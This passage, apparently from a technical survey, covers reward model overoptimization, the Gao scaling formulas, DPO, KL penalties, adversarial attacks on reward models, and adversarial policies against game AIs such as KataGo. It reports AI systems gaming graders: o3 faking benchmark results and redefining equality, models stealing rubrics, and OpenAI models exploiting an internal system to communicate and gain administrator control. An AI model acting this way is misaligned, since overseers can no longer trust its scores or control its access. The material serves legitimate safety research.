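best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the improvement fades. Each method has its own values of a and b.

A best-of-N curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25 (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic) has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/2b = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and the gold reward is 1. Reaching that peak takes the best of about 150 replies. At d = 3, which takes the best of about 22,000 replies, the gold reward falls to 0.75, and at d = 4 it is back to 0.

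The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.18, the peak is at d = 5.9, a KL of 35 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.07. The gain disappears only at about 259 nats. In the real curves, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-N's KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At equal proxy scores, PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak gold score, so it was not clearly more prone to exploiting the reward model.

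The best-of-N formula is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked higher and later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later argued that the KL worth using grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. The more capable policy was no better at exploiting the proxy, although two policy sizes are weak evidence.

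### Overrated replies that the model already writes

Best-of-N can only return replies that the unchanged model wrote, yet its gold reward still falls. Overoptimization can therefore happen even with text that the starting model would produce. Gao and colleagues print the replies that a small, 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Reply picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
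|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with winds full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into fossil-bearing rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

More selection replaced the right answer with confident wrong ones in grammatical English. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes of its own. (Single questions are much more erratic than the averages behind the formulas.)

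Simple noise in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

points of gold reward. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the figure is 0.8. It is never negative, so under these assumptions the gold reward keeps rising, only more slowly than the proxy promises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extrapolation. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better because they were better in its training data, then go on rewarding length where it no longer helps. They did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models were too weak, and they warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

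### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the reward as

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Subtracting one reply's reward from another's cancels the last term. Engineers can therefore put this expression into the usual preference loss and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without sampling replies or querying a reward model.

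Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarizers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. With the weaker KL constraints, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the fit is little evidence of a common mechanism.

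Rafailov and colleagues favor the explanation that the preference data leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible replies. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second, and nobody has rated the third. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them a probability of one half, or by giving both zero and always writing the third.

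If training finds exploits in a scorer, quality should fall at high KL, but quality also falls at high KL when there is no separate scorer. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves is therefore weaker evidence that training found exploits. To show that a policy has found an exploit, researchers need to read its outputs and check that the scorer overrates them.

### What a KL penalty changes

In Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's weight. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues cautioned that other training settings might change this result.

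Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by reinforcement learning. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but once runs with and without it reached comparable rewards, their images showed similar hacking. This judgment comes from looking at the images, not from a gold score, though it agrees with the language result.

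A KL penalty may even encourage a policy to exploit simple features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues found that a reply's length alone predicted the reward implied by the trained policy better in small models than in large ones, and better under tight KL constraints than under loose ones. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good replies from bad. Adding a correction for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

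So choosing the penalty's weight is mostly equivalent to choosing when to stop training. In practice, a strong penalty has the advantage over a stopping rule that it holds the policy in place if the run goes on too long. These experiments also concern exploits to which the starting model assigns fairly high probability, so they don't contradict the earlier calculation that a string of 20 very improbable tokens incurs a large penalty.

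### Repairing the reward model

Newer reward models are designed to remove the errors instead. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so a reply that only one of them overrates gains less. It takes several times as much compute to train and run as a single model, and it can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking (exploiting a scorer in reinforcement learning) without eliminating it.

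*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with a single model. An ordinary reward model multiplies a long list of features by fixed weights. This one treats both the features and the weights as uncertain, non-negative quantities and pushes most of them toward zero. The aim is to keep a few meaningful features and drop incidental ones such as length. The paper reports substantially less overoptimization than with strong alternatives. With either method, the policy is still trained to raise the resulting score.

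Liang and colleagues combined different rewards. Training only on GenEval, a program that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, produced the objects but often dropped the background. Adding a model of human preferences restored the background and delayed the hacking. The hacking still returned with enough training, and Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early.

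Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes could help more. If k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k, and each starts with a newly trained reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 5.9 from 1.07 to about 2.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Labelers would also have to keep pace, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it.

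### What the exploits look like

The exploits that appear in ordinary training are mostly patterns that the policy repeats across outputs. Duan and colleagues list response length, phrasing and style among the superficial cues that reward models overvalue. Flattery can also earn reward if labelers prefer replies that agree with them. In generated images, Liang and colleagues saw recurring styles, colors and layouts when the reward came from human preferences. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns.

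The best-documented case in a commercial product is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies after the launch of GPT-5.1. One source was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favor replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other replies to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

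During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to replies written with them. Some of these replies later became training examples for other models, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI began investigating because users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. No evaluation had flagged the problem, and a single mention of a goblin looks harmless.

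An adversarial picture of static gets its score from a precise arrangement of thousands of values that mean nothing to a person, whereas a goblin, an extra paragraph or a favorite color scheme is a simple feature that people can see and name. The starting model already produces such features occasionally, they get a slightly higher reward on many prompts, and training makes them common. One would expect this kind of exploit from a search that gets only scores and shares its weights across prompts. An input search that uses the gradient would be unlikely to stop at anything so mild.

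### Frontier models and programs that grade them

Programs now score much of the training for coding and mathematics, for example by running tests on the policy's code. Exploits of these graders look different from exploits of reward models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, mainly concerns OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When METR asked for a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timing accurate. In another case, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

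METR found such behavior in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST task set and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where it appeared in every run of one task. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model differed.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several cases of later models doing similar things.

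| Model | Test | Exploit | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MirrorCode, early version | Trying to steal the grading rubric | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp | Identifying the test and decoding its answer key | 2 successes and 16 failed attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Retrieving a known solution | 63% of successful solutions |

These rates aren't comparable, because some count attempts and others count successes. They also don't establish a simple trend with capability. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one model family as an exception, and a third in which more capable models cheated less.

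The model earns no reward in any of these tests. METR treats the behavior as evidence of what training had rewarded, since its tasks probably resemble the ones used in training. Some direct evidence comes from researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, who fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grader each wanted, then put human instructions in conflict with the grader. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored the grader, and this preference grew as training went on. The policy apparently moved toward seeking reward, though Turner was right that a rewarded policy need not do so.

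### Could the model already describe the exploit?

Models could often tell that a method was unwanted. When METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In another study that Rogero cites, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Knowing that a method was unwanted did little to stop o3 from using it. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 70% when METR added "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended.

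A model that describes a plan after making it didn't necessarily know the trick before training. In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic made sure of that knowledge by first teaching a pretrained model about ways to cheat. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where the model learned to use the exploits it already knew about and didn't have to discover them. Rogero recounts that the training also made the model more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research.

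Other cases involve more discovery. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents often cheated in "elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider." Rogero describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. The models presumably knew about software flaws in general but had to find these specific flaws themselves.

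### Two searches in one training run

Most of the search that found those flaws happened within single runs, while the agent's weights were fixed. During a run, the agent reads files, forms a plan, tries it and revises it. In Millidge's terms, this is direct optimization by a policy that amortized training produced. The weight updates then make successful plans more likely in later runs.

The earlier estimates of how many samples an exploit takes assumed that the policy writes the exploit string by chance, perhaps once in a million replies. But an agent that can read the scoring code may work out an exploit on its first attempt, and then even a short run contains plenty of examples to reinforce. Rarity therefore protects a scorer much less against flaws that the policy can find by reasoning than against strings that it would have to stumble on.

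Exploits of programs are therefore strong evidence that policy training can end in exploitation, but weak evidence that it finds what gradient search finds in a neural network. A capable model can follow the logic of a flaw in a program, but nobody has shown that a policy can reason its way to the string of odd tokens that a reward model overrates. However, METR expects similar behavior wherever a judge assigns the reward, with policies learning to convince the judge instead of doing the task. A policy could plan this persuasion as easily as it plans a false test result.

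Engineers could estimate how much each search contributes to a given run. Before training, they would give the starting model the same tools, ask it to list ways of cheating the scorer, and record how often it uses them unprompted. If every exploit seen at the end of training was on that list, training mainly selected among strategies the model already knew. Exploits that were not on the list and never appeared in many attempts by the starting model would be better evidence of discovery. Repeating the run with the scoring code hidden would show how much the policy depended on reading it.

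## One reward model under several kinds of search

Most of the comparisons so far are between searches that differ in both scorer and method. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) kept the scorer the same in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They attacked each reward model in three main ways: replacing words with synonyms, continuing ordinary training far past its best point, and training a policy to write replies that one reward model rates highly and another rates badly.

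### A policy rewarded for disagreement

The hostile policy needs two reward models. R₁ is the target, and R₂ stands in for a better judge. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For reply y to prompt x, the policy earns

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − 25, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's replies to prompt x. The deduction of 25 makes missing the threshold worse than almost anything else the policy could do.

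The weight λ was between 8 and 12. Suppose reply A scores 4 on the target and 1 on the second model, while reply B scores 0.5 and −2.5. With λ at 1, both earn 3 points. With λ at 10, A earns −6 and B earns 25.5. Pushing the target's score far above the threshold therefore adds comparatively little reward. The policy earns the most by writing replies that the second model rates very low and the target still rates above average.

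Training used a form of REINFORCE with four replies per prompt. Afterwards, a filter kept only replies that passed the threshold and for which the disagreement between the two models was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's replies.

Disagreement was a useful sign of bad replies only when it was large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among the starting model's replies and −0.70 among the hostile policy's. An ensemble that penalizes every small disagreement during ordinary training may therefore add mostly noise.

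### Success under a lenient and a strict test

In the simulated experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and labelled the training comparisons. R₁ and R₂ were 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same comparisons in different random orders.

The standard test counts an attack as successful if it produces two replies that the target and the gold model rank in opposite orders. This is easy to pass, because a target that agrees with the gold model on 80% of pairs would rank one pair in five in the opposite order without any attack. The strict test requires a reply that the target scores above the starting model's average and the gold model scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. If gold scores follow a normal distribution, only 2.5% of ordinary replies score that low.

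Four people's judgments served as the gold standard for three leading reward models. They judged 50 examples per method using the standard test, without knowing which attack had produced which reply.

| Target and test | Synonym swaps | Ordinary training, run too long | Hostile objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, standard test | 18.8% | 7.59% | 100% |
| Simulated, strict test | 0% | 1.34% | 100% |
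| Skywork-Gemma 27B, human judges | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, human judges | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron 340B, human judges | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The simulated results come from prompts held out from training, so the hostile policy learned exploits that work on new prompts. The human results have standard errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points, which are too large to distinguish synonym swaps from ordinary training.

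Language models' verdicts were less consistent than the table might suggest. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the synonym attacks on the Skywork model as successes, while Llama 405B counted 2%. Llama 405B also accepted 24% of the hostile policy's attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while people accepted 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial replies can fool the judges too, which would make the attack look weaker than it is.

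### Why the hostile policy did better

The hostile policy and the ordinary one both began as the same kind of 8-billion-parameter chat model. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights of both, and neither received the reward model's gradient. The difference between 7.59% and 100% therefore comes from the objective, including the information that the second reward model supplies, and from selecting the best attacks. It is not evidence about how training weights compares with searching over inputs.

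Bukharin and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured success with the strict test on training prompts, where the full method succeeded 92.9% of the time. Without the filter, success fell to 73.3%. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16.4%, presumably because the policy could then earn reward from replies that both models scored highly but by different amounts. Without the threshold, success fell to zero. A policy that only needs a low score from the second model can write replies that both models score low.

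The overtrained policy often earned its high scores with good replies that had minor quirks, such as too much formatting. But its simulated run lasted only 150 steps, and it performed best at step 50. If it used the same batches as the hostile policy, with 64 prompts and four replies each, its run included about 38,000 scored replies, roughly an eighth of the 320,000 in Thinking Machines' mathematics run. The run on real preference data lasted 240 steps.

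Ordinary training can produce much more reward hacking than it did in Bukharin and colleagues' run. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train another 8-billion-parameter chat model. Its rate of sycophancy, which includes abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. On coding tasks with visible tests, the share of replies that gamed the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. These policies were trained without a hostile objective.

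### Flaws found, and flaws both models share

The adversarial policy found a different weakness in each leading reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to replies without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

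Weak transfer partly results from the objective, which rewards replies that one model overrates and the other doesn't. If both models overrate flattery, the hostile policy gets no reward for it.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training comparisons, each with an ordinary reply marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack that had produced the adversarial replies no longer worked. Ordinary policy training against the repaired model then kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before. In the simulated setting, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main gain was longer training without harm. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks lacked variety. The procedure took three times as much compute as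 ordinary RLHF.

Beigi and colleagues tried this kind of repair on their own tasks. It reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 47.6% and test gaming from 56.9% to 36.4%, both still far above the starting model's rates. They attribute this to biases that the two reward models had learned from the same data. They instead trained a classifier to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations, while training a policy to earn reward without being detected. Using the classifier to reduce the reward for suspicious replies lowered sycophancy to 36.4% and test gaming to 18.4%.

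### Stronger searches over words

The synonym attack, TextFooler, is a weak input search. It used no gradients and tried 50 or 100 variants of each reply (the paper gives both figures). It is also poorly suited to the strict test, because a synonym swap preserves most of a reply's meaning and so can hardly turn an average reply into one of the worst.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, searched much harder. They edited replies that people had rejected until a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored them above the preferred reply. Each step of the search scored 256 candidates and kept the best 16. The search ran for up to 512 steps, for a maximum of about 131,000 candidates.

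| How the search proposed edits | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to characters and words | 93.3% | 98 |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 94 |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 49 |

So word substitution can be a strong attack given enough tries. These rates aren't directly comparable with TextFooler's, since Tamber and colleagues started with a bad reply and tested whether it could outscore a good one. Using the gradient made surprisingly little difference. Using a language model to choose words that fit the context helped more and also produced more readable text.

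Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against reward models built in the same way, with a KL penalty. Their main training runs lasted about 640 steps and scored roughly 330,000 replies. When the reward model and policy each had 8 billion parameters, a language-model judge preferred the trained policy in 55.5% of comparisons and the starting model in 39.2%. Input search could fool this type of reward model almost every time, but ordinary training against it still improved the policy on balance.

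Hardening the reward model against input searches slightly improved the policies trained with it. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on random edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the token embeddings. The judge preferred policies trained with these models in about 46% of comparisons, versus 39% to 43% for policies trained with the ordinary model. The hardened models also led to smaller KL divergences. Some flaws that input search finds therefore probably matter in training too. The hardened models might instead have helped because they were better in general, but a strongly hardened version helped about as much despite predicting ordinary preferences slightly worse than the unhardened model.

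### How far a rare reply can raise the average

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy away from text like the gibberish in Llama-Nemotron's exploits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail, depending on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as it does when the chance falls as 1/t³. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

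Their theorem states that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs it. Choose a high threshold t and make replies that score above t occur with probability c/t. Those replies contribute at least c to the average, however rare they are. If p is their original probability, the KL divergence is at most about

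(c/t) · log( (c/t) / p )

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this quantity shrinks toward zero as t rises.

Suppose the chance that a reply from the starting model has a reward above t is 1/t³, so that rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion replies. A policy that produces such replies once in a thousand raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.02 nats. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.2. When the extreme rewards come from the reward model's errors, average true quality can stay at the starting model's level while the measured reward grows without limit.

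The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would ever sample the one-in-a-trillion reply.

Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on replies within one standard deviation of average quality. Among replies with a measured reward above 6, overrated middling replies outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. Selecting for very high reward therefore returns mediocre replies, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

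### Looking for the extremes with a gradient

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two real reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. They also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

To look for scores too rare to appear in such samples, they used a faster variant of greedy coordinate gradient, a token search much like Wallace and colleagues' trigger search. After 1,000 iterations on texts of 133 tokens, the best text scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged 0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, an average of about one chance in 24,000 per token.

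A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average gain of about 0.02 points. With the same KL, best-of-N could choose among 1.7 million ordinary replies and gain far more. A KL penalty would therefore remove any benefit from this exploit. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so another text might score much higher.

Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, so that whatever makes a reply overrated also tends to make it bad. Better searches might also reveal heavy tails.

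Gradient search usually finds improbable text when it targets a language-model judge, as it does with reward models. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) compares short suffixes that make a judge answer "YES". Suffixes found with the gradient had perplexities between a million and 100 million, while suffixes sampled from a language model's own predictions had perplexities between 1 and 100. The paper treats the sampled suffixes as more realistic examples of what a trained policy would exploit.

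*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" on ten reward models. Because the search was exhaustive, no optimizer could have found a higher-scoring one-token answer. For one 2-billion-parameter model, the top answers were ordinary words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder". This fits Turner's expectation that a small set of actions leaves little scope for adversarial inputs. However, the reward models disagreed considerably about the ranking and undervalued references to some groups of people.

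### Gradient search and policy training on the same scorer

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Reward Under Attack*. They ran a gradient search and ordinary policy training on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The problems came from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

The gradient search looked for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. It began with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, which a gradient can adjust smoothly, and gradually forced each mixture toward a single token. For policy training, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model wrote its own solutions and received only their scores as feedback.

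| Reward model | Gradient search: score before and after | Policy training: score | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | about 0.1 → above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

On the Skywork model, both searches succeeded. The tokens found by gradient search also raised the average score of eight solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Many of these tokens were connecting words such as "Therefore". The trained policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, their average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so by that measure style accounted for 43% of the gain from training.

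On the Qwen model, the gradient search did worse than adding nothing, while policy training succeeded completely. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest score given to any step, so a reply with no mathematics had no wrong step to lower it.

However, the gradient search could only insert tokens into a solution whose errors stayed in place, so it had to raise the reward model's score despite them, while the policy could leave the solution out. An input search allowed to replace the whole reply would probably have found the empty sentence too. Eight solutions are also a small sample. The policy was so small that it could solve few AIME problems to begin with, so its low accuracy mostly shows that higher scores brought no improvement.

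Even so, anyone choosing between the two reward models with this gradient search would have picked Qwen, and the policy would have exploited it within 100 steps of training. Tamber and colleagues come closest to such a comparison for whole-reply reward models, but they did not check whether their policies exploited the same flaws as their edits.

### Training without the language prior

The policies above mostly wrote readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary chat model as the policy. A fixed random table replaced each token it wrote with another before the reply reached the reward model, so fluent English became gibberish. Training used only the target reward model's scores, with no second reward model and no KL penalty.

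The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 points, and random tokens averaged −3.42. During training, the scrambled replies' scores rose from −18.15 to 43.78. All 800 test replies consisted of repeated fragments of code and several languages, and all of them outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. On a similar reward model built from Qwen, 92.9% of replies outscored GPT-5's.

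Training a policy only to score highly can find gibberish that a reward model overrates, even without a hostile objective. Random gibberish scored badly, so the search had to find particular patterns. It could do this in stages because the scores were on a graded scale.

Some of these exploits depended on the whole text, so a check on shorter excerpts would have missed them. In a variant with a different replacement table and policy, replies averaged more than 30 points at the full 2,048 tokens but about 7 when cut to 1,792.

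Scrambling the vocabulary leaves the policy's architecture, weight count and feedback unchanged, but removes the usual advantage of readable text. The result supports the view that the language prior, more than weight-space training, keeps ordinary policies from producing gibberish. Repeating the run with an unscrambled vocabulary and the same settings would show how much the prior protects against this, and for how long.

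## Game-playing policies trained to beat a fixed opponent

Game-playing policies often start training from random weights, with no language prior to keep their behavior close to normal. Several groups have trained such policies to beat one opponent with frozen weights. The opponent takes the place of the scorer, the result of the game is the reward, and an exploit is a way of winning that a competent opponent would refute. None of these attackers had access to the opponent's gradient.

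### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents practice against older versions of their opponents. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. When the victim's weights are fixed, the victim is part of the attacker's environment, so beating it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attackers trained with PPO and received a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

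Training the attacker took 20 million time steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the number used to train the victims, and about eight hours on four processor cores. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of the blocker by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical value. As expected, this helped the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the attacker, however, the masked runner won 99% of games. The attack therefore works through what the victim observes, as an adversarial image does, but the attacker is limited to observations its body can produce.

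Strange behavior alone was not enough to win reliably. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout.

The attack also had clear limits. In sumo, a robot loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls fewer of the victim's inputs (15 instead of 24), but a four-legged body may also be harder to topple.

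Training the runner further against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is closer to legitimate blocking.

### How the attack on KataGo searches

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, is far better than any human player. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. They capture groups of stones by filling every empty point next to them. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. Without search, KataGo plays like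 a weak professional, and with about 128 or more visits per move it is superhuman.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a much smaller network to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

A normal tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searching player would. That assumption would hide exactly the blunders an attacker wants to find. At each of KataGo's turns in the tree, the attacker's search therefore samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's own network gives. At its own turns it follows the move with the highest value of

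average estimated result + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability that the attacker's network gives to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have worked well so far, and the second favors moves the search has rarely tried. With p at 0.2 and N at 101, the second term is 2α for an untried move and 0.2α after nine visits.

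This version treats KataGo as if it did not search. A more exact version runs the full search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits.

A network with random weights would lose nearly every game against KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The attacker first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. The attacker's network also learned to predict other features of the game, such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from a loss.

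### A premature pass

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training it took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the rules in use then score the board as it stands. KataGo had surrounded a huge territory, but it did not count because a few of the attacker's stones were still inside. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted lead was about 134 points, although one more move would end the game with KataGo losing by about 86.

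Human players would agree to remove such stray stones before counting, and some people objected that KataGo had only been playing as humans do. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on the same rules it lost under.

However, the attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. At 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 or more the attack stopped working. Untrained opponents could also beat KataGo when it played without search. One that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as white, and another that played entirely at random won every game against an earlier KataGo network.

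### The circular group

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to stop it from passing when a pass might still affect the result. The first attacker lost every game against this version. The researchers trained a second attacker from random weights, with a longer curriculum that ended with KataGo using 131,072 visits per move.

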